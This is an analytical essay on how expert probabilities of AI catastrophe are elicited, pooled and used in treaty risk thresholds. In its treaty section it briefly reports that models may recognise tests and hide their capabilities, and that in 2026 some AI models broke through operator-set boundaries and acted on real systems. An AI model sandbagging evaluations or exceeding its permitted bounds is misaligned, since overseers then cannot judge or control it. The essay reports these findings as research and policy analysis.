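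Using medians and allowing for overlap would together reconcile the two studies. If every rating fell to a third of its value and each catastrophic future involved five of the risks, the total would be about 17%. This is only an illustration, because medians don't add up as neatly as means, but it shows that the two groups may not disagree much about the world. It also shows that the 10% line is a weak basis for conclusions. Saeri and colleagues describe it as a reference level for comparing risks and say that small changes to the scale could move a risk across it. They also say that forecasting websites agree "within an order of magnitude", but this is weak support because 10% is within an order of magnitude of both 1% and 100%.

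### Priorities, responsibility and warning signs

Separate ratings can be useful even if their overall level is wrong. If experts overestimate every risk by a similar amount, the order stays the same, so a government can still learn which risks to look at first. The order is only approximate, because the top three risks have the same mean severity to two decimal places and the 95% intervals of all five overlap. Different experts also rated different risks, and specialists in weapons may be more pessimistic than specialists in false information. Environmental harm had 34 raters, so one expert changing from 0% to 100% would raise its average by about three percentage points.

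All the experts answered one question about the whole list, choosing the three risks that most concerned them. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralization at 23.5%. Both also ranked near the top for severity, which makes their position more credible. But overreliance on AI ranked eighth for concern and twentieth for severity. Some experts may have worried about a slow loss of skill and judgement that a scale based on deaths, money and rights doesn't capture well.

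The difference between the two scenarios shows how much experts think mitigations would reduce each risk, which a ranking by severity doesn't. A government might first deal with a risk that mitigations would greatly reduce, even if it is smaller than one they would hardly change. Saeri and colleagues urge caution here, because a risk that starts high has more room to fall. They also didn't ask what any measure would cost or which ones would work. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* suggests that problems caused by market concentration or the replacement of workers may need competition policy and labour protections as well as safeguards on AI models, a conclusion that a single P(doom) couldn't support.

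Experts also rated who was most vulnerable to each risk and who was most responsible for dealing with it. They considered users and the wider public highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks. They gave the most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The researcher Peter Slattery told MIT Sloan that laws or treaties may be necessary, because competition gives companies and governments little incentive to slow down or invest enough in safety.

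Dividing the problem into 24 risks revealed less about responsibility than one might expect, because the same groups were rated responsible for almost all of them. The experts' comments are more informative. On job losses, one expert compared AI developers to makers of solar panels, who don't owe coal miners compensation, and argued that companies that replace workers with AI should look after those workers. On fraud, another thought that holding regulators responsible was like blaming judges for crime. These disagreements are about duty, so better estimates of the danger would not settle them.

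A list of separate risks also makes it easier to decide what to watch. For fraud, a government can follow reported losses. One expert judged power centralization by the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, where the ten biggest companies made up 38% of the index. The MIT team also runs a tracker that links risks to more than 1,400 recorded AI incidents. Risks that already cause frequent harm are the easiest to monitor. For misalignment and dangerous capabilities, Saeri and colleagues note that there is no historical rate to compare the estimates with, and a low count of incidents could be falsely reassuring.

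### Interactions, double counting and the missing total

Some of the 24 risks cause others. Competitive dynamics and governance failure don't kill anyone directly, but they make it more likely that someone releases a dangerous system. One expert gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads to other harms, including racing and unsafe deployment. Another described interactions between AI agents more as a catalyst for other risks than as a separate risk. But a commenter gave lack of transparency a low rating because other categories already covered its consequences. The experts therefore handled double counting differently, and averaging their answers hides this.

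How the researchers grouped the risks affects how large a problem looks. Three of the 24 categories concern false information, deliberate disinformation and the loss of a shared reality, while a single category covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, nuclear and autonomous weapons. If the researchers had split the weapons category into five and merged the three about information, someone counting the risks above 10% would have formed a different impression of the same dangers.

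Rating risks one at a time also leaves out the harm they could do together. One expert imagined three large AI companies collecting vast amounts of personal data and selling it to a government, which then uses it for surveillance. A democracy with strong courts might tolerate the loss of privacy, the concentration of power or the surveillance on its own, but together they could weaken the courts too. An expert who rates privacy alone has no obvious place to record that danger.

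Saeri and colleagues point out that a single AI model might help people carry out cyberattacks, spread disinformation and develop weapons, so one safeguard on that model could reduce several risks. A government that counted the effect on only one risk would undervalue the safeguard, but adding up the reductions across all the risks would overvalue it by counting some catastrophes more than once.

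A government needs an estimate of the overall danger to make decisions about AI as a whole, such as whether to slow its development, and the Delphi study doesn't provide one. It also doesn't separate extinction from lesser catastrophes. The top level of its scale runs from a loss of $100 billion, roughly a thousandth of what the world produces in a year, to the end of humanity, so an expert who expects a costly wave of cybercrime could give the same answer as one who expects everybody to die.

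Most of this would be easy to fix. The researchers could keep the 24 ratings and also ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe from any AI risk and the chance of extinction. Comparing the first answer with the sum of the ratings would show how much overlap the experts had in mind, and any expert whose first answer was lower than one of their ratings would have to reconsider.

### Describing the dangers without probabilities

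Other assessments avoid these problems by giving no probabilities. The International AI Safety Report 2026, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, catalogues threats ranging from biased algorithms to a catastrophic loss of control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) examines six dangers in more detail: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict. Chin describes each by seven characteristics, including intent and reach, and traces how a hazard could lead to harm.

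This approach suits dangers that experts understand better than they can measure. A government can use a description of how a terrorist might get from an AI model to a working weapon to see where it could intervene, whatever the probability. A description can also keep distinctions that a rating loses. Chin separates a sudden loss of control from a gradual one because an emergency shutdown might stop the sudden kind but would be little use if society had slowly come to depend on AI. In the Delphi study, an expert on misalignment had to combine any such scenarios into one set of 100 points.

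However, a catalogue can't show how much more attention one danger deserves than another. A minister who reads about biased hiring software and an engineered pandemic in the same document still has to divide a budget between them, and will do so using their own guess at how likely each is. The catalogue also still reflects its authors' judgements of likelihood. Choosing six dangers to examine implies that they matter more than the ones left out, but readers can't tell by how much.

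Descriptions are also harder to prove wrong than probabilities. If no catastrophe happens by 2030, that will count against the estimates of an expert who gave 18 risks a 50% chance each, but a well-described pathway will be as plausible as before. The inconsistency between the Delphi ratings and the panel's forecast was visible only because both groups gave numbers. Researchers could learn more by starting with a few clearly separated pathways, as Chin does, and then asking experts for the probability of each and of the total.

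## Combining many answers and reporting what experts do not know

Researchers usually have to pool a panel's answers, which means combining dozens of probabilities into one by a stated rule. When the answers are as far apart as they are for AI, the rule can affect the result more than the choice of experts does.

Suppose one expert puts the risk of an existential catastrophe at 0.1% and another puts it at 25%, the starting medians of the two groups in the adversarial collaboration. The arithmetic mean is 12.6%. The other common rule uses odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The experts' odds are 1/999 and 1/3, and the geometric mean of these is

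√(1/999 × 1/3) ≈ 0.018,

which is a probability of 1.8%. The arithmetic mean is seven times as high. To bring it down to 1.8% without changing the rule, the organisers would have to recruit 14 sceptics for every worried expert.

### What each rule assumes

The arithmetic mean is correct if one expert has taken all the evidence into account, the other adds nothing, and nobody can tell which is which. There is then a 50% chance that the right figure is 25% and a 50% chance that it is 0.1%, which makes 12.6% overall. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends the mean on these grounds. However, Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, think the arithmetic mean can be a fair compromise between people but makes poor use of their evidence.

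For experts who have the same evidence and interpret it differently, Dietrich and List favour geometric pooling, which for a yes-or-no question is the geometric mean of odds. This method has external Bayesianity, meaning that the result is the same whether new evidence is used to update each expert's answer or the pooled answer. For example, if a warning sign is ten times as likely to appear when a catastrophe is coming as when one is not, seeing it multiplies everyone's odds by ten. The geometric mean then rises to 15% either way. The arithmetic mean is 39% if the two experts revise their answers before pooling and 59% if the organisers pool first and then revise the result, so an organiser could move it by 20 points by choosing when to release the evidence.

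Neither average suits experts who have separate evidence. If several climate scientists each find different evidence that raises their estimate to 90%, the group's estimate should be above 90%. The right combined estimate depends on where the experts started. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who both arrive at 25% from independent evidence. Their combined estimate should be 10% if both started at 50%, because each found evidence against the event, but 50% if both started at 10%, because each found evidence for it.

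AI experts mostly read the same research, so the geometric mean seems the best fit of the three. But *Geometric Pooling*, by Pettigrew and Weisberg, shows that it also blends people's starting assumptions. The sceptics and the concerned group seemed to differ largely in their assumptions, so 1.8% is more a compromise between two outlooks than a summary of evidence.

The geometric mean is also very sensitive to tiny answers. If the sceptic says one in a million instead of 0.1%, the arithmetic mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean falls from 1.8% to 0.06%. A single answer of 0% makes it zero, whatever everyone else says. In the survey experiment, a new answer format cut the public's median by a factor of 750,000, which is a good reason not to use a method that depends so heavily on such small numbers.

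The arithmetic mean has the opposite weakness. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* explains that random errors push it towards 50%, because someone who believes the probability is 0.1% can carelessly write 5% but can't err as far in the other direction.

A commenter under the LessWrong post reports that the median and the geometric mean of odds have both beaten the arithmetic mean on Metaculus's yes-or-no questions. That is useful evidence for ordinary forecasts, but the rules differ little when answers are moderate. For answers of 20% and 40%, the arithmetic mean gives 30% and the geometric mean of odds gives 29%. We therefore can't tell from success on such questions which rule to use for answers of 0.1% and 25%.

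Many studies report the median because a few careless or tiny answers barely change it. But it can hide a split. If eleven people say 0.1% and eleven say 25%, the median is 12.6%, halfway between the two middle answers, although nobody gave that answer. One more sceptic would lower it to 0.1%, and one more worried expert would raise it to 25%. The median also doesn't show how high the answers above it are. A median of 5% would stay the same if everyone above it changed their answer from 6% to 90%.

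### Weighting experts by their test results

Any of these rules can give some experts more weight than others. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed the classical model in the 1980s, which bases the weights on a test. Colson and Cooke (2018) explain it in *Expert Elicitation*.

Experts answer the questions of interest along with test questions from their field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each quantity, they give a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. On ten test questions, the true value should fall outside an expert's range about once. Bad luck alone would produce three or more misses 7% of the time, four or more 1% of the time, and five or more 0.2% of the time. The accuracy score is a probability of this kind, so a very low score means that bad luck is an unlikely explanation for the expert's errors.

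A second score rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can avoid misses by giving very wide ones. The method multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, drops experts whose accuracy score is below a cutoff, and takes a weighted arithmetic mean of the remaining experts' distributions. Accuracy affects the weights much more than narrowness does, because accuracy scores vary between experts by factors of thousands or millions, while narrowness scores typically vary by a factor of about three.

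In one study, nine experts estimated the damage from invasive species that ships had brought to the Great Lakes. They also answered 13 test questions on things such as the weight of fish caught commercially in 2006, which government reports later revealed. Their accuracy scores ranged from 0.45 to less than one in 100 million, and two of the nine received all the weight in the combined answers. Those answers scored 0.93 for accuracy, compared with 0.04 when all nine experts counted equally.

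Across 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, only 87 of about 320 experts had accuracy scores above 0.05, the usual threshold below which errors are considered too large to attribute to chance. Weighting experts by performance gave a better combined score than weighting them equally in 31 of the studies. That comparison favors performance weighting because researchers used the same test questions to set the weights and judge the result. When they set the weights with some of the questions and checked them on the others, performance weighting did better in 26 of the 33 studies. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* acknowledges that even this does not test performance on the questions of interest, whose answers seldom become known.

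An expert's reputation is a poor substitute for a test of their performance. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of one another matched experience and publications but not performance. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) points out that ignoring performance makes sense only if the differences between experts are due to chance.

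The method's weak point for AI catastrophe is its test, because the test questions have to resemble the questions of interest. General-knowledge questions don't work, since experts do no better on them than other people and their scores don't predict how well they do in their own field. Colson and Cooke's ideal subject is the toxicity of a new substance in humans, where experts can start from measurements in other organisms. There are no such measurements for AI extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the whole subject as one with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes."

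Organisers could weight experts' answers by their accuracy on near-term questions about AI benchmarks, chip prices or losses from cybercrime. But in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on near-term questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk, so these weights would probably favour neither high nor low estimates. Colson and Cooke also warn that nobody may have predictive skill when an outcome depends heavily on human behaviour, and an AI catastrophe would depend partly on what companies and governments do.

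The classical model is more promising for narrower AI risks. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists AI-assisted cyberattacks among the most developed areas of AI risk modelling, and benchmarks already measure how well AI models perform security tasks. The classical model can also weight AI forecasters. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to groups of language models, and the test questions identified the unreliable ones.

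### Separating evidence from ignorance

Better weights still produce a single probability, which doesn't show how much the experts know. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes asking experts for more than a probability. He distinguishes randomness, such as which side of a die will come up, from ignorance, such as not knowing what is on the sides. He thinks that most of the uncertainty about AI risk is ignorance and that probabilities are a poor way to express it.

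Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. A reasonable estimate of the chance of rolling a star is 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star. But the chance could be as low as 1/6, if none of the unseen sides has a star, or as high as 4/6, if all of them do. Lohn calls the 1/6 Belief, the strength of the evidence for a claim, and the 4/6 Plausibility, which is what remains after subtracting the strength of the evidence against the claim from 1.

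For AI, each expert would divide 100% between certainty of catastrophe (*C*), certainty of no catastrophe (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). The other quantities follow from these:

Belief = *C*

Plausibility = 1 − *N* = *C* + *I*

Probability = *C* / (*C* + *N*)

Experts can therefore mean very different things by the same probability, or have the same Belief while giving very different probabilities. The table shows the die example and some of the ways Lohn divides the two groups' answers from the adversarial collaboration.

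| Case | *C* | *N* | *I* | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 17% | 67% | 33% |
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.05% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned, mostly ignorant | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 0.05% | 99.85% | 25% |
| Concerned, no ignorance | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

In the second and third rows, the groups' probabilities differ by a factor of 250, but their Belief in catastrophe is identical. They would agree about the evidence for a catastrophe but disagree about the evidence against it and about how much they don't know. Lohn presents this only as a mathematical possibility. He thinks the groups' Beliefs probably did differ, because the concerned group gave weight to the extinctions that followed the arrival of cleverer species.

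The example also depends heavily on the formula for probability, which leaves out *I*. This amounts to assuming that the unknown sides resemble the known ones. Someone could just as reasonably give each unknown side of the die an even chance of having a star, which raises the probability of a star from 33% to 42%. If we split the groups' ignorance evenly in the same way, the sceptics' probability becomes 25% and the concerned group's 50%, so the same evidence now produces a twofold gap instead of a 250-fold one.

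### Two experts at 15% and 20%

Lohn then combines the estimates of two imaginary experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. The result depends on what they mean by the remaining 85% and 80%.

If the remainder is ignorance, neither expert has any evidence against catastrophe. Lohn compares such experts to a witness who is 80% reliable and accuses someone of a crime. The accusation supports 80% Belief in guilt, but the other 20% is not evidence of innocence. For the two experts, the chance that neither provides any evidence is 0.85 × 0.80, or 68%, so the combined Belief in catastrophe is 32%. Plausibility is 100% because there is no evidence against catastrophe.

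If the remainder is certainty of safety, the experts partly contradict each other:

- Both support catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03
- Both support safety: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68
- They conflict: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29

Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, so Belief is 3% and Plausibility is 3% + 29%, or 32%. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales what is left, so Belief is 0.03 / 0.71, or 4.2%. Plausibility is also 4.2% because no ignorance remains. Lohn suggests that Yager's rule may be better when experts disagree because each has only some of the relevant knowledge.

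An analyst might also treat the experts as only 30% reliable and count the other 70% as ignorance. The two rules then give nearly the same results, with a Belief of about 8% and a Plausibility of just under 60%.

Dempster's rule combines expert estimates of 15% and 20% into 4.2%, which is lower than either. The rule gives the same answer here as starting at even odds and treating each expert's estimate as separate evidence. Both estimates are below 50%, so both count as evidence against catastrophe. But few people would start at 50% for an AI catastrophe. If both experts had started at 5%, the same estimates would be evidence for catastrophe, and the combined probability would be about 46%.

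Both rules require experts to be independent, with assessments that rest on different evidence. If two experts have read the same articles, counting them separately counts the articles twice. The error grows quickly with the size of the panel. If ten experts each assign 15% to catastrophe and treat the remainder as ignorance, the combined Belief is 80%. If they instead assign the remaining 85% to safety, Dempster's rule gives 1 in 34 million.

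For experts who share their evidence, Lohn recommends applying logarithmic pooling, also called geometric pooling, to *C*, *N* and *I*. With the two experts at 30% reliability, it gives a Belief of 5.2%, between their individual figures of 4.5% and 6%. Logarithmic pooling is the safer choice for most AI panels. Lohn also says that external Bayesianity makes the order of combining experts irrelevant, but that is a different property. If you pool two experts equally and then pool the result equally with a third, the third gets half the weight under either kind of mean.

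### Objections to Belief and Plausibility

Lohn accepts that the new quantities are as hard to elicit as probabilities, since both are "attempts to quantify the unknowable". He also accepts that people's answers about Belief may be less accurate because they have had more practice with probabilities. However, it may be easier to judge how reliable an expert is than whether the expert's claim is true.

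He also concedes that the different rules can give strange and varied results. Suppose one expert is 99% certain that terrorists caused an AI disaster, another is 99% certain that a rogue AI system did, and each gives the remaining 1% to a software fault. The fault is the only cause they both allow, so Dempster's rule assigns it 100%, although both experts thought it very unlikely. Yager's rule assigns 99.99% to ignorance, which is more sensible but not very useful.

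A more practical problem is that Plausibility is high for anything we know little about. An alien landing within ten years may have a Plausibility close to 100%, because nobody has much evidence against it. Lohn expects high Plausibility could lead governments to take more aggressive action on AI. But a government can't prepare for everything it can't rule out, so it still needs some idea of how likely each danger is to choose between them. Estimates with a wide gap between Belief and Plausibility, such as 3% and 97%, are also hard to prove wrong because they are consistent with almost any outcome.

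Lohn's main aim is clearer communication, and his case for that is stronger. He wants policymakers to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. An expert can answer both questions in words, without any rule for combining the numbers. The answers would help a minister distinguish an expert who has studied the danger and found it moderate from one who says 25% with little to base it on.

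### Ranges and full distributions

A range is simpler, as long as the expert explains what it means. "Between 1% and 20%" could give the lowest and highest figures the expert finds reasonable, or it could show where they expect their estimate to fall after another year of research. Without an explanation, readers can't tell which is meant, and pooling such ranges would mix different quantities.

A full distribution can show whether an expert's 10% is an average of very different possibilities, as in Bates's example of the house that a bad electrician may have wired. It can therefore also show whether more research is worth paying for.

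Lohn objects that distributions impose a structure, such as a bell curve, that the evidence rarely justifies. Experts can partly avoid this by giving a few percentiles, as they do in the classical model. Unlike Lohn's two questions, however, a distribution still doesn't separate evidence for a catastrophe from evidence against it.

Averaging the ends of experts' ranges can produce a range that excludes every figure they considered reasonable. For example, if one expert says 0–2% and another says 30–50%, the averaged range is 15–26%. Colson and Cooke found a similar problem when they averaged experts' percentiles in the 33 studies. The combined ranges were narrower, but in 18 of the studies their accuracy score was below 0.05. Averaging the distributions would preserve both experts' views, with one peak near 1% and another near 40%. Publishing each person's answer would also preserve their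 views and let readers apply whichever pooling rule they can defend.

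## Thresholds, legitimacy and national sovereignty

Readers of a survey can choose their own pooling rule, but a law triggered by an estimate has to specify the rule in advance. Suppose a treaty requires AI development to stop if the estimated risk exceeds 5%, and two experts give estimates of 0.1% and 25%. Development would stop under the arithmetic mean (12.6%) but continue under the geometric mean of odds (1.8%), so the treaty's drafters would have decided the outcome when they chose the formula, perhaps years earlier.

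The experts would also know that their answers could affect the decision. That would give someone who favours a pause a reason to round up, and someone whose employer would lose billions a reason to round down. Nobody could detect either bias, because no later event will show whether 4% or 6% was right.

A risk threshold can fail to trigger a policy when it is needed if forecasters assume the policy will take effect. A reader's comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* uses asteroids as an example. If we were sure to deflect any asteroid heading for Earth, the probability of extinction by asteroid would be close to zero, but we would still need to deflect them. Similarly, suppose the risk from AI is 10% without a pause and 0.5% with one, and a treaty requires a pause when the estimated risk exceeds 1%. Forecasters who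 expect the treaty to work will estimate 0.5%, which is below the threshold, so there is no pause and the risk is 10%.

The treaty would therefore have to use a conditional probability, the risk if development continues without a pause. The commenter doubts that this has a clear meaning for AI. Companies work on making their systems controllable anyway, because customers want products that follow instructions, so forecasters would have to guess how much of that work to assume. A treaty could reduce the problem by specifying which safety measures forecasters should assume.

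### A limit borrowed from nuclear reactors

At least one treaty proposal includes a numerical risk threshold. In late 2024 the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, described a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in Time magazine. The countries that signed it, including at least the US and China, would halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would decide when that point had been reached. Developers could still build general-purpose systems if they showed a regulator that a model's risk of loss of control was below, "say, 0.002% per year", which the Observatory describes as the accepted safety threshold for nuclear reactors.

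*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) gives a fuller version of this proposal. The institutes would first set a threshold for the amount of computation used to train a model, which regulators can measure. Above that threshold, public bodies would examine each model at intervals during training, with access to its inner workings. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, the country concerned would have to make sure development paused. The treaty would ideally cover military models too.

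The computing threshold only determines which models are inspected. Other proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set it anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, but once countries agree on a figure, they can check whether a training run exceeds it. The decision to pause depends on whether the risk is "unacceptable", a term the treaty's provisions don't define numerically.

The limit of 0.002% (1 in 50,000) a year is about 0.02% over a decade. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is at least 500 times as high. The comparison is rough because Hubinger estimated the chance that AI kills everyone, whereas the limit is for loss of control, which people might survive. Hubinger's estimate also covers all AI systems together, while the limit applies to each model. If fifty models each carried the maximum risk independently, the total would be about 0.1% a year, or 1% a decade.

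The nuclear comparison is loose. Scholefield and colleagues cite a goal of the US nuclear regulator that the chance of damage to a reactor's core should be below 1 in 10,000 a year, which is five times the 0.002% limit in Time. But a damaged core is a much smaller disaster. The accident at Three Mile Island melted part of a core and caused no immediate deaths. If a loss of control killed everyone, a 0.002% annual risk would mean about 160,000 expected deaths a year. The limit is therefore lenient by the nuclear industry's standards, even though it is far below what most AI experts believe the risk to be.

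### Whether anyone could show that a risk is so low

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, an AI catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity, which is not the same as loss of control. The superforecasters' median forecast of such a catastrophe by 2030 implied an annual hazard of about 0.001%, half the limit. The AI experts' median implied 0.04%, about twenty times the limit. Even after the two groups had worked on the same question for four months, the limit would have allowed AI development under the superforecasters' forecast and stopped it under the experts'.

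Asking more people would not help much, because answers about tiny probabilities depend heavily on the wording of the question, and forecasting scores hardly distinguish between 1% and 0.01%. A panel might well agree on 0.001%, which would show what its members believe. But there would be no grounds for thinking they could tell 0.001% from 0.01%, and the limit lies between the two.

Experience alone also can't show that the risk is below 1 in 50,000 a year. Being 95% confident of that would require about 150,000 years of operation without a loss of control, which would take a hundred similar models 1,500 years.

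A developer could instead argue from a model's design or test results that it cannot escape control. Then the possibility that the argument is wrong becomes the main risk. If the risk would be zero were the argument sound, the total is

P(loss of control) = P(argument is wrong) × P(loss of control if it is wrong).

If the second probability is 1% a year, the regulator has to be 99.8% sure of the argument to meet the limit. At 10% a year, that rises to 99.98%. Few arguments about a new technology deserve that much confidence.

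The limit is easiest to meet when a model is clearly too weak to cause harm. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model is probably safe in a given respect if it fails a test of the relevant dangerous ability, though passing doesn't necessarily make it dangerous. But the UK's institute says such tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. Models may also recognise when they are being tested and hide what they can do, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). As models improve, fewer will fail the tests, and failing will be weaker evidence of safety.

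Expert elicitation cannot show that a capable model meets the limit. A regulator who applied the limit strictly would ban every model that informed people seriously suspect could escape control. That may be a sensible policy, but governments should then debate it as a ban instead of presenting it as a measurement.

"Loss of control" also needs a definition. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes incidents in July and August 2026 in which several AI models broke through the boundaries their operators had set and acted against real systems. If such incidents count as loss of control, the current rate is thousands of times the limit, but if only a permanent loss counts, there has never been a case.

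### What states would have to accept

Governments could object to a binding estimate on several grounds, including the choice of experts and question. The leaders of AI safety organisations gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 0.38% for extinction by AI, so the choice of panel and wording largely determines the answer. Governments have already complained about who controls AI assessments. The UK government alone set the procedures for the first international report on advanced AI safety, chaired by Bengio, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024). Ireland's representative objected that the tone of the report's interim version was "excessively negative".

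Other governments have some say in the report, but it is a small one if the conclusions can shut down a national industry. For the latest edition, 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated one adviser (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

Another objection is that outsiders could halt a national programme. Scholefield and colleagues' proposal partly avoids this because each country would enforce pauses within its own borders. They also expect that only a country's own institute may have the clearance to examine its most sensitive models, so other institutes would have to accept its results. But they don't say what happens when institutes disagree. Suppose any one of seven institutes could order a pause, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly condemning a safe model. If their errors were independent, the model would face a 52% chance of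 a needless pause. If all seven had to agree, any country could protect its own companies by having its institute vote no.

Secrecy is a harder problem, because an examiner who can see how a military model works may learn what it can do, and even announcing a pause reveals to a rival that the country has built something powerful. Scholefield and colleagues propose tracking AI chips, monitoring the energy use of data centres and inspecting sites. They compare this to the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which inspectors can visit a suspected site. Customs and financial records would be the easiest evidence to collect, but would reveal the least about a model. They could show that a country has bought many chips, but not whether the system it trained is dangerous.

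Finally, a rival may gain from a pause. Suppose two countries each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a combined risk of 9.75%. If one stops, the risk falls to 5%. But if the other then sees a chance to win and takes more risks, raising its own chance to 8%, the first country has given up its whole AI programme to reduce the danger by less than two percentage points. This is a strong argument against pausing alone but a much weaker one against a treaty that binds both countries, where the worry is that the rival will cheat. The essay in Time correctly argues that countries that have signed will want to verify one another's compliance, but they may still refuse inspections of their own programmes.

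Some of these objections appear in official statements. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the US rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The US Department of War wrote in its AI strategy of January 2026, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." China has been more receptive to international bodies, and its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation in July 2025. Estonia's ambassador to the UN, Rein Tammsaar, told Kawamori in *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* that the concentration of leading developers in two countries "leaves other countries with a lot of questions".

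None of these statements was about a risk limit, so the US and Chinese responses to one can only be inferred. Kratsios's position seems to rule out an international panel with the power to halt American projects. China's support for cooperation doesn't imply that it would accept inspections. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) believe that China cannot accept outside access to its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and that the US sees no reason to constrain its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home. These are the judgements of analysts at Chatham House, a London think tank, not official positions. The US did suspend foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, which suggests that it objects less to restricting AI than to letting others decide when to do so.

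### The risk that other states bear

Sovereignty is also an argument for a treaty. A country that risks human extinction imposes that risk on every other country, most of which have no say in the decision and little share in the profits. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so if an American company's AI killed everyone, about 96% of the victims would be from other countries.

A government that counts only its own citizens' deaths will accept too much risk. Suppose a safety measure is worth its cost at a probability of 0.1% if the US government counts deaths worldwide. If it counts only American deaths, the loss is 25 times smaller, so the measure seems worthwhile only once the probability reaches 2.5%. Between those two probabilities, rejecting the measure would be rational by the government's own accounting but would harm the world.

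One objection to outside control is that AI's benefits also cross borders. A pause in one country could delay medicines for people in other countries who had no say in it. Every country also exposes its neighbours to some danger, from its power stations and laboratories, for example, without giving them a veto. The case for outside control depends on the size of the risk, and is overwhelming at 10% a decade but very weak at one in a billion. It therefore matters whose estimate is used, and a country can't reasonably insist on being the only judge of a danger it creates for others.

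Countries have accepted limits for similar reasons before. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that the 1986 Chernobyl disaster led to international rules on nuclear safety. Fallout had crossed borders, and nobody could dismiss the danger as speculative. They conclude that binding rules on AI may become possible only after a crisis. Governments can prepare by drafting treaties and giving safety institutes formal emergency powers.

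### Reasons the public can accept

Even a government acting within its own borders must justify what it does. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that someone who gives odds on the Kentucky Derby owes nobody a reason, because listeners can ignore the odds, whereas citizens can't ignore a law. They argue that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that acts on a forecaster's probability must be able to explain it to the public, which it can do only if the forecaster has explained it first.

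The need is greater when most of the burden falls on a few people. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a ban on releasing powerful AI models openly, for anyone to download and change. Researchers and small companies that rely on such models would lose a great deal, and they would not learn why from a panel's median estimate of 3%. This part of the argument is persuasive, and would be even if the 3% were correct, because people who have to obey a rule deserve to know the reasoning behind it.

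Advocates of precaution reply that by the time governments have good evidence, it may be too late to decide. The UN panel calls this the "evidence dilemma". Its co-chair, Bengio, told Kawamori that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm. A government could justify a restriction on those grounds without citing a percentage, by arguing that nobody can show these systems are safe and that a mistake might be irreversible. Many people accept similar reasoning for medicines, which companies must test before selling.

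Narayanan and Kapoor consider the freedom of people who want to build and use AI, but the case for precaution also rests on the freedom of people who never agreed to take part in a dangerous experiment. A company that exposes people to such an experiment owes them an explanation, just as a government does.

A drug company can meet its burden of proof by running a trial, but no trial could show that a capable AI model poses a risk of less than 0.002% a year. Requiring proof that nobody can provide amounts to a ban, and the people who would have benefited from the technology can fairly ask for a justification. Precaution also doesn't help us decide which dangers to take seriously, since nobody can rule out even far-fetched ones such as an alien landing.

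When plausible estimates run from far below 1% to 20% or more, whether development continues depends more on who bears the burden of proof than on the estimates. If developers must prove safety, development stops, and if the government must prove danger, it continues. The provisions of the conditional treaty contain both rules. Under one, the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk. The next requires a pause if they determine that it does. If nobody can determine a model's risk, only the first provision calls for a halt. Negotiators would have to settle which rule applies before it made sense to debate the 0.002% figure.

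### Panels that assess and do not decide

Existing international panels avoid most of these disputes because they have no power to stop anything. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members come from every region, serve in a personal capacity, and published their first report on 1 July 2026. They aim to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The panel sets no rules and enforces no standards (The Next Web, *UN’s first global AI science panel*, 2026).

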